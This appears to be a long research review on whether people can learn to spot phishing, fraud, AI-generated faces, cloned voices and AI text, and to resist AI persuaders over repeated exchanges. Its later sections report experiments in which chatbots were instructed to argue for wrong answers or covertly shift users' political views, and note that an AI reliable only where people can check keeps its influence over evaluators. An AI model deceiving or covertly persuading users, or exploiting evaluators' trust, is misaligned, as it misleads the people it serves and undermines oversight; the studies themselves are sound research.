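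This variation can mislead an employer that has no untrained group for comparison. If it sends the vacation email in January and the Outlook email in October, its click rate will fall from about 31% to 2% even if nobody has learned anything. The variation also helps attackers, because one who tried all ten emails and then sent only the most effective would raise the click rate from an average of about 13% to 31%. That gain is more than ten times as large as the reduction from training.

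The 1.7-point difference understates a lesson's effect on those who saw it, because people in the training groups saw one only if they clicked. The share of all employees who had clicked at least once grew from 9.7% after the first month to 56% after the eighth. If it grew steadily, about 30% of the people in the training groups had seen a lesson by the time a typical later email arrived. The 1.7-point difference across the whole group could then mean a difference of five or six points among those people, which is still small compared with the 29-point difference between the most and least effective phishing emails.

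Even when people saw a lesson, they completed it only 24% of the time, and in 37% to 51% of cases, depending on the type of lesson, they closed the page immediately. People who had completed an interactive exercise were later about 19% less likely to click than those who had seen one without finishing it. There was no such difference for pages of advice. Ho and colleagues take this as some evidence that the interactive exercise itself helped, since careful people could have finished either kind of lesson. But finishing the exercise meant answering every question, while finishing the page took one click at the bottom, so the exercise probably selected more strongly for careful people.

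The medical centre also requires a general security course every year. Employees who had taken it within the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year before. This comparison shows no sign of a benefit that fades with time, but it can't rule out a small permanent one, because everyone has to take the course and there is no untrained group to compare.

Clicking a link is also less serious than typing a password into the page behind it, and the trial measured only clicks.

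### Why other trials found larger benefits

Many earlier studies of phishing training reported more success. Ho and colleagues point out that most of them used volunteers in laboratories, who in one case spent 15 minutes on the training. At the medical centre, more than half of the lessons lasted less than ten seconds. Some studies in real workplaces also found that clicks fell over time, but they had no untrained group for comparison, so the drop could have come from learning or from less convincing emails.

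Large workplace trials of phishing training with proper comparison groups have mostly found small effects or none. In one trial, which followed 14,000 employees for 15 months, those who were shown a lesson after clicking on a simulated phishing email did worse on later ones than those who weren't. A smaller trial by some of the same researchers found a slight improvement, but emails warning of consequences for future failures worked just as well. The benefit may therefore have come from being reminded about phishing rather than from the lesson's content.

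Phone calls to people at high risk have worked better, according to the summaries by Jensen and colleagues. In a 2003 study by the AARP Foundation, an American charity for older people, volunteers phoned 119 people named on call sheets the FBI had seized from fraudsters. The volunteers warned some of them about telephone fraud and asked the others questions about television. Within five days, a caller tried a fake sales pitch on them, and those who had been warned were significantly less susceptible.

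A larger study from 2014 did the same with 895 past victims, and called them back two or four weeks later with a mock fraud. Some had been warned about that fraud and others about a different one. Both warnings helped. The warning about the same fraud led more people to refuse outright, but its effect appeared to weaken with time, while the effect of the other did not. People seem to have applied a warning about one fraud to another, which is what those who teach people to recognize manipulation techniques hope for. But neither study seems to have included an honest sales call, so the warnings may instead have made people more suspicious of callers in general.

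A personal call may work better than a web page partly because people listen to it. Results also depend on what researchers measure and when. Burke and colleagues' lesson reduced interest in fraudulent offers by about 40% on the day it was given, but the effect had nearly vanished after six months. The phone studies tested people within a month at most. Compared with Burke and colleagues' six-month result, the Ugandan result is unusually good, and a second trial should confirm it before other countries rely on it.

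### What caution costs

In a survey that Kubilay and colleagues cite, 71% of self-employed Kenyans said they limited their use of digital financial services because they feared fraud. Some of that caution may be sensible, but it also means that honest companies lose business and customers miss out on a convenient way to pay. Employers, health services and governments in poorer countries also rely on text messages to reach people, and a message about a vaccination doesn't help someone who takes it for a scam.

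Suppose that one in ten of the messages people receive is a scam, and that the Kenyan tips have the same effect in daily life as in the experiment. Out of 1,000 messages, people would then catch 8 more scams but also reject 81 more genuine messages, about ten for each extra scam caught. The tips would be worthwhile only if falling for a scam does more than ten times as much harm as ignoring a genuine message. In daily life, people would probably reject fewer genuine messages than this, because the researchers deliberately chose ones that were hard to classify.

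Companies can reduce the harm that fraud-spotting tips do to honest senders by leaving shortened links and urgent demands out of their own messages, at least until swindlers copy the new style.

People can become more cautious about fraud without avoiding honest services. In Uganda, the share of users who saved through mobile money was 2.9 percentage points higher among those trained with the game, and the share who felt the service was safe was 5.3 points higher. Bird and Mazer attribute this to people being able to tell genuine contacts from fraudulent ones, but trained users may also have felt safer just because they knew what to do about a suspicious call. Testing the first explanation requires sending people both kinds of message and recording which they answer. *Effects of Fraud on Digital Services Use* (Barasa et al., 2026) describes an experiment in Kenya, registered in July 2026,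 that will measure people's responses to genuine and fraudulent texts and their use of digital services.

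## Learning to spot AI-generated faces, voices and text

Tips for spotting AI-generated faces go out of date when someone releases a better generator, just as tips for spotting fraud do when swindlers stop making spelling mistakes. People learn to treat a flaw, such as earrings that don't match, as a *cue*, an observable feature for deciding whether something is fake. The next generator makes that mistake less often, and people who still rely on the cue mistake fake faces with matching earrings for real ones.

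### How the flaws disappeared

Most experiments on synthetic faces have used StyleGAN, a series of programs from the chip company Nvidia. They are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces faces and a second learns to distinguish them from photographs. The first network improves using feedback from the second. The original StyleGAN dates from 2018, StyleGAN2 from about 2020 and StyleGAN3 from 2021.

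Early AI faces often had distorted teeth, ears that didn't attach properly, glasses that merged into the skin or backgrounds that bled into the hair (Gilbert, 2026, *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*). These cues gradually became less useful. *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* (Rehman, Meier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 experiment in which people judging StyleGAN2 faces were right about half the time without help, and 59% of the time when they were taught about the flaws and given feedback on each answer. A 2023 study found no significant benefit from advice about flaws.

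AI-generated hands improved later but faster. Extra fingers gave away many AI images in 2022 but became much rarer during 2023, as Midjourney and other image generators improved. By July 2026, Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) listed sixth fingers and odd earrings as cues people had learned to look for with limited success. All these dates are rough because a cue stops working at different times for different generators. For example, some StyleGAN3 faces still have strange teeth.

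A cue can also fail even if the generator doesn't improve, because a fraudster can throw away the flawed pictures. If 80% of a generator's faces have a visible flaw, the fraudster has to generate five on average to get one without a flaw. A different prompt may also remove the flaw, as Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* points out.

### Lessons about flaws

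Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested a five-minute lesson on spotting faces generated by StyleGAN3 in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*. Participants saw six flawed faces with explanations, such as "This face has a 'middle tooth'", and then practised on up to 20 faces with feedback. The flaws included misaligned teeth, odd hairlines and mismatched ears or earrings, according to the University of Leeds' *Learning to spot AI generated faces*. Of the 664 participants, 283 were super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces.

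In the first experiment, people saw one face at a time and said whether it was real. Untrained super-recognisers caught 41% of the fakes, and trained ones caught 64%. Among people with typical ability, the figures were 31% without training and 51% with it. These percentages don't account for real faces mistaken for fakes.

Rehman and colleagues gave 95 people a longer lesson on examining each part of the face, while 89 others took a coffee break. The fake faces came from a StyleGAN2-based tool and a diffusion model, a newer type of generator that starts with random noise and removes it step by step. The table compares the two studies. The false alarm rates for Gray and colleagues are rough estimates from the average d′ and c, and the d′ values for Rehman and colleagues come from the group averages.

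| Group | Fakes caught | Real photos called fake | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray: typical viewers, no lesson | 31% | about 46% | −0.49 |
| Gray: typical viewers, lesson | 51% | about 51% | −0.07 |
| Gray: super-recognisers, no lesson | 41% | about 37% | 0.02 |
| Gray: super-recognisers, lesson | 64% | about 37% | 0.74 |
| Rehman: coffee break | 58% | 22% | 0.99 |
| Rehman: lesson | 79% | 37% | 1.15 |

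Untrained people of typical ability called real photographs fake more often than they called fakes fake. Psychologists call this AI hyperrealism, and it explains the negative d′. The lesson raised people of typical ability to chance, while super-recognisers became able to tell real faces from fake ones. In the study by Rehman and colleagues, the lesson mostly moved people's threshold for suspicion, as the Kenyan fraud tips did. Overall accuracy afterwards was 71.1% with the lesson and 68.3% without it, and the difference was not significant.

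In their second experiment, Gray and colleagues showed people a real face and a fake side by side and asked which was fake. Typical viewers were right 42% of the time without the lesson and 48% with it, while super-recognisers were right 54% and 64% of the time. General suspicion can't raise these scores, because every pair contains one fake, so the lesson improved people's judgement. Typical viewers who took it still did no better than chance, which is 50%.

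The trained and untrained participants in these experiments were separate samples, not one group split at random, and nobody tested them again later. The training also depends on fakes having flaws that people can detect, so Gray and colleagues expect its benefit to shrink as generators improve.

### Why people stay confident

In *Too good to be true* (2026), Dunn, White and colleagues removed faces with obvious flaws before the test. The faces apparently came from StyleGAN2, since Gray and colleagues say that those in an earlier version of the study did. The 89 people in the comparison group were right 50.7% of the time and the 36 super-recognisers 57.3%, according to Dolan's *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* (2026). Gilbert reports that people were consistently confident, even when their results didn't justify it.

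This confidence may come from one-sided feedback. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) suggests that people remember the fakes they caught and never find out about the ones that fooled them. For example, someone who saw 20 fake profile pictures in a month and noticed only the four with crooked glasses would think they had caught every fake, although they had missed 80% of them.

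People may also practise on fakes that are too easy to spot. Amy Dawel, a psychologist on the team, told Gilbert that many people feel confident because they have played with tools such as ChatGPT, whose pictures are less realistic than those of the best face generators. Two other studies fit this explanation. Before any lesson, participants in the study by Rehman and colleagues caught about 90% of the diffusion faces but only 25% of the GAN faces, though each group judged few pictures of each type. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), 1,664 people judged real photographs alongside portraits made in July 2025 with ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3, and were right 85% of the time. Among participants using phones, those who said they looked at texture or a painting-like appearance did better than others.

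Someone can be good at spotting ChatGPT portraits in 2025 and still fail with a face from a much older program. Newer programs don't always make images that are harder to detect. Still, *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* reports that people couldn't tell ChatGPT's pictures of celebrities from photographs.

The link between confidence and accuracy also varies between studies. In *AI Hyperrealism* (Miller, Steward and colleagues, 2023), the people who made the most errors with StyleGAN2 faces were the most confident. In Kim and Kim's study, more confident people did better, with a correlation of 0.41 among phone users. Confidence may be a fair guide to accuracy unless the cues people rely on mislead them about that generator's output.

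Kim and Kim also found that people who had seen more AI content were more accurate, as one would expect if they were learning. But the correlation was only 0.25 on phones and 0.13 on computers, and people who use AI a lot differ in other ways. Accuracy fell from about 88% among people in their twenties to 66% among people in their sixties, so many older people lacked whatever skill younger people had picked up.

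### Training overall impressions

Below-chance results are hopeful because people who score below chance must be noticing something relevant and misreading it. Someone who picks the fake from a pair only 42% of the time would get 58% by reversing every answer. Dawel, Mah and colleagues report in *People can learn to spot AI faces* that StyleGAN faces tend to be more symmetrical, proportional and attractive than real ones, and less expressive, distinctive and memorable. People judge these six qualities reliably, but they often assume an odd-looking face is the fake.

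In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) therefore had 45 people rate about 100 faces on the six qualities. They told participants which faces were AI-generated, but participants had to work out whether a high rating on each quality suggested a real face or an AI-generated one. Before and after about an hour of this training, participants tried to pick out the one StyleGAN3 face from sets of three faces that were not used in the training. Average accuracy rose from 40% to 80%, where guessing would give 33%. Everyone improved, and confidence began to match accuracy only after training. A separate group took the test twice without training, and their results ruled out practice at the test as the explanation. A Canadian laboratory got equally strong results.

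As with the pairs, general suspicion can't explain these gains. They are also far larger than the gains from lessons about flaws, though the tests differ too much for an exact comparison. Five months earlier, Gilbert had reported that the super-recognisers' limited success suggested people could not easily learn this skill.

The University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (September 2026) announced a similar course, DISCERN-AI, which takes 15 to 20 minutes. In the first part, trainees learn that a proportionate, familiar-looking face is more likely to be AI-generated and a memorable one more likely to be real, which is the opposite of what people assume. The second part covers cues people overlook, such as the polished quality of many AI images. In the third, they learn to ignore smooth skin and smiles, which don't help. According to a project outline from the university,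 trainees practise one feature at a time on a mixture of real and AI-generated faces, guessing before they see the answer.

*Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* reports four experiments with 661 people on a training programme called DISCERN-AI. People did worse than chance at telling StyleGAN2 faces from real ones without the training, and better than chance after it. In the last two experiments, people who had taken a shortened version were still above chance 20 days later. The university says that trainees caught more fakes and mistook fewer real faces for fakes. Tina Seabrooke, who co-led the work, had earlier criticised research on the *Bad News* game for treating people's suspicion as if it were skill.

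Each course tested people on faces from the generator it had used in training, which was StyleGAN3 in Australia and StyleGAN2 in Southampton's DISCERN-AI experiments. In the terms used for prebunking lessons, these were new-example tests. Dawel and colleagues say they have no evidence yet that their method works for other generators.

DISCERN-AI's advice may work less well on newer generators. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) tested 172 young adults on faces from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model. Participants were right 65% of the time, and the fakes lacked the hyperrealism of StyleGAN faces. Participants rated the fakes slightly more distinctive than the real faces (3.18 against 3.05 out of 5), whereas DISCERN-AI teaches that distinctive faces are more likely to be real. Those who said they relied more on the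 smoothness of the skin were more accurate, but DISCERN-AI teaches people to ignore this cue.

These differences are small, the 40 faces were more ethnically varied than those in some StyleGAN studies, and DISCERN-AI's trainees never took the Firefly test. But they might well do worse on it than people without the training, because a lesson that fits one generator can mislead people when the next one errs in the opposite direction.

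Training can help people tell current diffusion images from real photographs. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) gave 32 intelligence analysts a 30-minute course. The analysts' accuracy rose by 9 percentage points, mainly because they correctly identified 14.2 points more of the real photographs. Assuming half the images were real, they caught only about 4 points more of the fakes. The course taught them to look for recurring visual inconsistencies while allowing for uncertainty, which may be why they became less suspicious of real photographs.

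### Cues that a computer can use

Computer models trained on DISCERN-AI's cues reached 94% accuracy, better than the human trainees, according to the university. The British Psychological Society's *AI faces seem realer than real* (2023) reported a similar finding by Miller and colleagues: an algorithm could use 14 attributes from their study to detect AI faces. So the attributes contain more information than people use. A model can give each attribute the right weight every time, while a person has to weigh symmetry against expressiveness at a glance, and at first takes some attributes as evidence for the wrong answer.

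Anyone who makes fakes can use the same model. They could generate many faces and keep those the model scores as most human. If the model catches 94% of fakes, they would need to generate about 17 faces on average to find one that gets through. More thoroughly, they could train the generator to produce faces that the model scores as human, much as a GAN's first network learns to beat its second. Rehman and colleagues point out that the cues in their own lesson could help improve generators too. The trainer then has to find new cues and teach them to everybody again, which is more work than rerunning the search.

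Dawel and colleagues hope that overall impressions will remain useful cues for longer than flaws, because these impressions reflect biases inherent in generative AI. A program that learns from millions of faces tends to produce faces close to their average. The results with Firefly suggest that this tendency isn't universal.

A better reason for hope is that fakers may not want to remove the cue, which is the face's average look. That look makes StyleGAN faces convincing to untrained people, who take oddness for a sign of AI. In an invented example, an average-looking fake fools 70% of untrained people and 30% of trained ones, while a more distinctive fake fools 50% of both. The average-looking fake then fools more people as long as fewer than half of the audience are trained. A small group of trained people, such as staff who check identities, could keep their advantage for years if fakers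 aimed at the general public, but would lose it sooner if fakers aimed at them.

### Cloned voices

People find cloned voices harder to detect than AI-generated faces. Ivory and colleagues played the same 172 participants real recordings and voices cloned with a tool from the company ElevenLabs. Participants were right 54% of the time, and their d′ was 0.20, compared with 0.85 for faces. Yet they were about as confident as they had been with faces. They were no more likely to be right about a voice when they felt more confident, and if anything were slightly less likely.

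People also seem to judge voices by a cue from older technology. Participants who paid more attention to inflection, the emphasis and emotion in speech, were more likely to call a voice human but no more likely to be right. Ivory and colleagues suggest that people expect synthetic speech to sound flat because they are used to older text-to-speech programs. They also cite research showing that many people take an accent as a sign of a real speaker. Participants who paid more attention to breathing did slightly better, but a sound that specific is easy to measure and therefore easy to imitate.

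Skill at spotting fake faces barely predicted skill at spotting fake voices, accounting for about 2% of the variation. Someone who has learned to spot fake portraits shouldn't expect to detect a clone of a relative's voice on the phone. Better clones can also harm honest speakers. In an earlier experiment that Ivory and colleagues describe, real voices seemed less real to listeners who heard them alongside good clones than to those who heard them alongside cruder synthetic speech.

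### Marker words in text

Most people are also poor at recognising AI-generated text. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) cites a large cross-country study from 2024 in which people often did no better than chance at identifying AI-generated images, audio or text, and tended to think AI-generated items were human-made.

People who use AI heavily for their own writing can be far better at spotting AI-generated text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) had annotators judge 300 articles. The majority vote of five frequent users was wrong about only one article, even though the researchers had disguised some of the AI text by paraphrasing it or making it sound more human. These annotators had no special training. They relied heavily on typical AI vocabulary, but also noticed formality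 and a lack of originality. Most readers working alone could not match the combined judgment of such experienced users.

Vocabulary is the easier of these cues to remove. In early 2024, researchers and journalists drew attention to words that ChatGPT overused, such as "delve". Geng and Trotta (2025) found in *Human-LLM Coevolution* that "delve" and several similar words became much less common in the abstracts of scientific papers soon afterwards. "Significant", which ChatGPT also favours but fewer people notice, kept becoming more common. Geng and Trotta think some authors had begun to choose or edit the AI's output more carefully. Changes to the models could also have contributed.

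Such a cue can weaken quickly when writers start avoiding it. Suppose, for illustration, that AI helped write 20% of abstracts, and that "delve" appears in 5% of those and 0.5% of the rest. An abstract containing the word then has a 71% chance of being AI-assisted. If writers delete the word until only 1% of AI-assisted abstracts contain it, the chance falls to 33%. A reader who still treats "delve" as proof of AI use will then falsely accuse someone two times out of three.

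### Detectors and provenance labels

Automatic detectors go through the same cycle as people. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) compares detectors on successive versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. PatchCraft was 85.6% accurate on version 1.3 and 38.5% on version 3, and RINE fell from 81.6% to 38.7%. Another detector, DeFake, did slightly better on the later version. Dawel and colleagues say that converting a picture to another file type is enough to fool some detectors.

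General-purpose AI models are quickly getting better at detecting fakes. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 of them on portraits from Kim and Kim's study. The best models available in June 2026 only matched people in their twenties and thirties. Four weeks later, the new GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, compared with 88.5% for people in their twenties. Claude Fable 5 caught every fake but also called 22.7% of the real photographs fake. People as a group had no bias towards answering "real" or "fake", while the models' bias, measured by c (where 0 means no bias), ranged from −1.10 to 1.45. Changing the four labelled examples that each model saw first, together with random variation between runs, changed at least one answer for about a quarter of the pictures.

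A developer can correct a detector's consistent bias by adjusting its threshold, and can retrain it on a new generator much faster than anyone can retrain the public. But a faker with access to the detector can search for images that pass it, and people who trust its results may stop examining images themselves.

Provenance labels show where a file came from without relying on flaws in it, so they don't become obsolete as generators get more realistic. A camera or an AI generator can attach a signed record of the file's origin or hide a watermark in the image itself. But labels are easy to remove or avoid. Taking a screenshot usually removes the signed record, and a fraudster can choose a generator that adds neither a record nor a watermark.

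How people interpret a missing label matters as much as the label itself. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 pictures are AI-generated and 120 of those are labelled. Of the 880 unlabelled pictures, 80 are still AI-generated, or about 9%. The share would be far higher among pictures from fraudsters, who have a strong reason to avoid labels. If people take a missing label as a sign that a picture is real, labelling the AI images that are shared honestly will make the deceptive ones more convincing.

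The opposite rule, trusting only photographs with a camera's signature, would catch most fakes but also reject every honest photograph without one. If only a tenth of honest photographs had signatures, the rule would reject the other 90%. It makes more sense for a newspaper or an insurer, which can ask the sender for the original file, than for someone scrolling through a feed. Even a valid signature shows only where a picture came from, so a real photograph of one flood can still appear with a caption about another.

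## People facing the same AI persuader again and again

Detectors and labels help people find out whether a machine made something. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice usually knows a machine wrote it, but needs to learn when the advice is wrong. Unlike a person looking at a single fake portrait, they can also remember what the chatbot told them before.

### A quiz with a paid persuader

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people an online quiz and paid them for correct answers. The quiz had ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts. Of the 888 people, 180 worked alone. The others discussed every question in a live chat with a persuader. For 354 of them the persuader was another participant, and for the other 354 it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic.

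For each question, persuaders were randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful".

| | Alone | Human persuader | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the persuader to the right answer | – | 85.1% | 88.6% |
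| Followed the persuader to the wrong answer | – | 35.4% | 45.7% |
| Accuracy when the persuader argued for the right answer | 70.2% | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy when the persuader argued for the wrong answer | 70.2% | 62.4% | 55.1% |

People working alone got about 30% of the questions wrong, so people in the other groups would have given many of their wrong answers without any persuasion. Compared with people working alone, Claude lowered accuracy by 15.1 points when it argued for wrong answers, and human persuaders lowered it by 7.8. The human persuaders had a reason to try hard, but they weren't professionals, and they wrote about 14 words per question, while Claude wrote about 70.

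### From the first question to the tenth

Claude led human persuaders by about 13 points at the first question. That lead shrank by about one point with each further question, which would leave about four points at the tenth. Human persuaders were as effective at the end as at the start. In a follow-up study, DeepSeek v3 began about 7 points above the human level and lost about 0.8 points per question.

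Most of the decline occurred when the AI argued for the wrong answer. Compliance with Claude fell by 1.58 points per question when it argued for the wrong answer, and by 0.45 points, which was not statistically significant, when it argued for the right one. The declines with DeepSeek were similar, at 1.29 and 0.43 points. People seem to have learned to resist bad advice while still following good advice.

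Signal detection makes that less certain. Count rejecting wrong advice as a hit and rejecting right advice as a false alarm. The averages and slopes then give rough values for Claude at the two ends of the quiz:

| | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First question | 47% | 9% | 1.25 | 0.69 |
| Tenth question | 61% | 13% | 1.40 | 0.41 |

Most of the change is in the threshold, as it was for many players of *Bad News*. If the threshold alone had moved, people would have rejected 17% of the right advice by the end, and the data aren't precise enough to rule that out. People clearly became warier of Claude, but they may not have become much better at telling its good advice from bad.

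Liu and colleagues also looked at what happened after someone had apparently seen through the persuader, meaning that they stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while the persuader argued for the wrong one. Compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% before this to 60.5% after it, and with DeepSeek from 67.0% to 57.4%, but with human persuaders it hardly changed (60.0% and 59.1%). People who see through a persuader probably know more than others and would comply less anyway, but that should have lowered the figure for human persuaders too.

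Human persuaders may have kept their influence partly because it was small to begin with. People followed them to wrong answers 35.4% of the time, not far above the 30% error rate of people working alone. At the tenth question, people still followed Claude to wrong answers about 39% of the time.

Style may also matter. Claude used more words such as "absolutely" and "completely", which were associated with higher compliance, but a source that sounds certain loses more credibility when it turns out to be wrong. Both models repeated rhetorical patterns more than people did. A newer Claude model counted an average of 5.3 such patterns in Claude's conversations, 5.7 in DeepSeek's and 3.1 in those of human persuaders. This repetition could have helped quiz takers recognise a tactic and discount it, as persuasion knowledge theory would predict.

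These analyses of learning were exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed to them in advance. The quiz also took place in one sitting. The persuader, Claude, had the same instructions throughout and was not trained on the quiz takers' responses, so it didn't adapt.

Both models are also old. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies, including the quiz, of models up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found no overall difference between AI and human persuaders. But *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, raised more money for charity than experienced fundraisers did. People might take longer to see through such a model, or might never do so.

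### Finding out that the AI was wrong

The quiz takers who became warier after seeing through Claude had been sure of the right answer. People who aren't sure need another way to tell that an AI is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether feedback provides one.

In their third experiment, 420 students answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then reconsidered five of them with advice from an AI. About half had a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, while the rest saw only a one-line hint. For each student, the AI argued for the right answer on all of the first four questions or for the wrong answer on all four. The fifth was the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the AI always argued against that answer. A random half of the students saw the correct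 answer after each question. The table shows how many students in the conversation group gave up their correct answer to the fifth question.

| | After four questions of right advice | After four questions of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the bottom row is not statistically significant. Without feedback, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times.

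Feedback can also teach people to trust an AI too much. Two-thirds of the students who had seen the AI proved right four times then let it talk them out of an answer they had been about 95% sure of. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI mostly starts high and falls when people see mistakes, but this result suggests that trust can also rise when people see the AI proved right.

In their first experiment, all 123 students got feedback, and the fifth and last question was one they knew little about. They accepted the AI's answer to it 95% of the time if the AI had been right on the earlier questions, and 61% if it had been wrong. So the distrust they had learned on questions where they had firm opinions carried over to one where they had almost none. But when the AI had a good record and then argued for a wrong answer, 96% of students accepted it. An AI that is reliable wherever people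 can check, and wrong elsewhere, could therefore keep almost all its influence.

Distrust was a disadvantage when the AI was right. A bad record reduced the AI's effect on students' confidence more when its final answer was true than when it was false. The reduction in the AI's effect on which answer they chose did not clearly differ in this way, and Jones and colleagues advise caution about the result.

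In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone got feedback. GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people on the last question after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. In the quiz, people had also changed their response to an AI more than to a person. People may expect a machine to be more consistent. Human advisers also made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they argued for the right answer, so being right may have earned them less credit.

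### What disagreement can teach

People can sometimes learn about an adviser without feedback, by noticing how often it disagrees with them. Jones and colleagues prevented this by choosing the first four questions so that each student had been right about two and wrong about two, and the AI agreed with the student on two and disagreed on two. A perfect adviser and a hopeless one therefore disagreed with the student equally often.

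Say a person is right with probability a and the AI with probability q, and their mistakes are unrelated. On a question with two possible answers, they agree with probability

aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

If a is one half, this is one half however good the AI is. The table compares an AI that is right 95% of the time with one that is right 50% of the time. The last column shows how many questions it takes for the difference in agreement to exceed two standard errors, a common rough test for ruling out chance.

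| Person's own accuracy | Agreement with the better AI | Agreement with the worse AI | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 50% | 8 |
| 70% | 68% | 50% | 31 |
| 55% | 54.5% | 50% | about 490 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | No number is enough |

People who took the quiz alone were right 70% of the time, so someone facing the persuader would normally learn little about it from ten agreements or disagreements. They can learn much more from a single question if they are certain of the answer. This may be why compliance fell so clearly after people had kept a right answer with high confidence.

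The calculation assumes that people decide on their own answer before they hear from the AI. If they read its argument first, they may agree with a mistake they would otherwise have noticed, and then treat their agreement as evidence that the AI is reliable.

Outside experiments, people may not learn whether an AI's advice was right, even when they know the outcome. Someone who follows its advice on a job application and gets no interview can't tell whether the advice was bad or another candidate was better. Historical and political questions may never have an agreed answer. People also tend to ask about subjects they don't know, which is where they are least able to spot mistakes.

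Feedback helps only if people act on it. *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* describes experiments in which people could consult a chatbot while solving reasoning problems. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, they were right about 46% of the time without it, 71% when it gave correct answers and 31% when it gave wrong ones. Paying people for each correct answer and giving them feedback changed their overall performance, but wrong advice still made them less accurate.

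*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) points out that people may also change their opinion of an AI without relying on it any less. In Jones and colleagues' second experiment, which gave no feedback, students rated how often each AI was wrong on a seven-point scale. They gave the consistently wrong AI 4.0 and the consistently right one 3.0, yet they accepted the wrong AI's final answer 89% of the time, compared with 90% for the right one. A survey of these students' opinions would have suggested some scepticism that their decisions did not show.

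### When familiarity builds trust

Much of the advice people want from AI can't be marked right or wrong. *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), followed 992 people who talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. Over five days, participants came to feel closer to the chatbot, found it more competent and useful, and became more willing to take its advice.

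Ratings of closeness rose by about 0.15 points per session, and ratings of competence and usefulness rose by about 0.14 each. Willingness to take advice rose by about 0.08. These changes are small, but they are all in the opposite direction to the decline in the quiz.

Some people used a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, some used one that knew their answers to a long questionnaire, and the rest used one with no personal information. Closeness, competence and usefulness rose at much the same rate in all three groups, although the researchers had expected personalisation to matter. At first, people with personalised chatbots were less willing to take advice than the others, perhaps because the chatbots seemed presumptuous.

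People rated the responses about equally appropriate throughout, so a general drift towards higher ratings doesn't explain the results. But everyone in the study used a chatbot, so there was no comparison group to show how such ratings would have changed without one. About a tenth of those who began the sessions dropped out, and the analysis excludes them. The study also can't show that the added trust was a mistake, because the advice may have been good. The researchers tested only at the end whether people would accept impossible suggestions from the AI, so they couldn't tell whether this kind of reliance had grown.

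Trust can also grow over a longer period without making people much easier to persuade. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot for everyday use. During the first four weeks, average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. They then randomly assigned 3,160 users to either an ordinary chatbot or a persuasive one for eight weeks. The persuasive chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

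The hidden persuasion shifted people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, and the effect showed no sign of building up from week to week. At the end of the study, some of the people who had used the ordinary chatbot had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, which shifted their views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

Participants rarely discussed basic income with the chatbot during the eight weeks, though. Even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to encourage the topic, 40% of people in the hidden-persuasion group never saw it mentioned. Those whose chatbot argued for basic income had an average of three relevant conversations, and those whose chatbot argued against it had fewer than two. If the whole effect came from the 60% who saw a mention, the effect on them was still only about 0.06 standard deviations. The experiment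 suggests that ordinary users are partly protected because they talk to chatbots about other things.

Evaluators don't have that protection, because their job is to consider the AI's answers. They are more like the people in the openly persuasive conversation, except that they face the AI many times. *Talk2AI* (2026), a collection of persuasive conversations that 770 Italian adults had with AI over four rounds, could help show how influence and trust change over repeated conversations.

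### Whether evaluators get better at the job

People can learn a lot about an AI's reliability when the task is simple enough. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants used an AI's reported confidence to predict whether its answer was correct. Some saw an overconfident AI, some an underconfident one, and some an AI that was more likely to be wrong when its confidence was high. With practice, people improved in every case, including at telling right answers from wrong ones. But they had only one number to interpret, whereas an evaluator reading a long answer has to find the useful cue first, and a persuasive argument may draw attention away from it.

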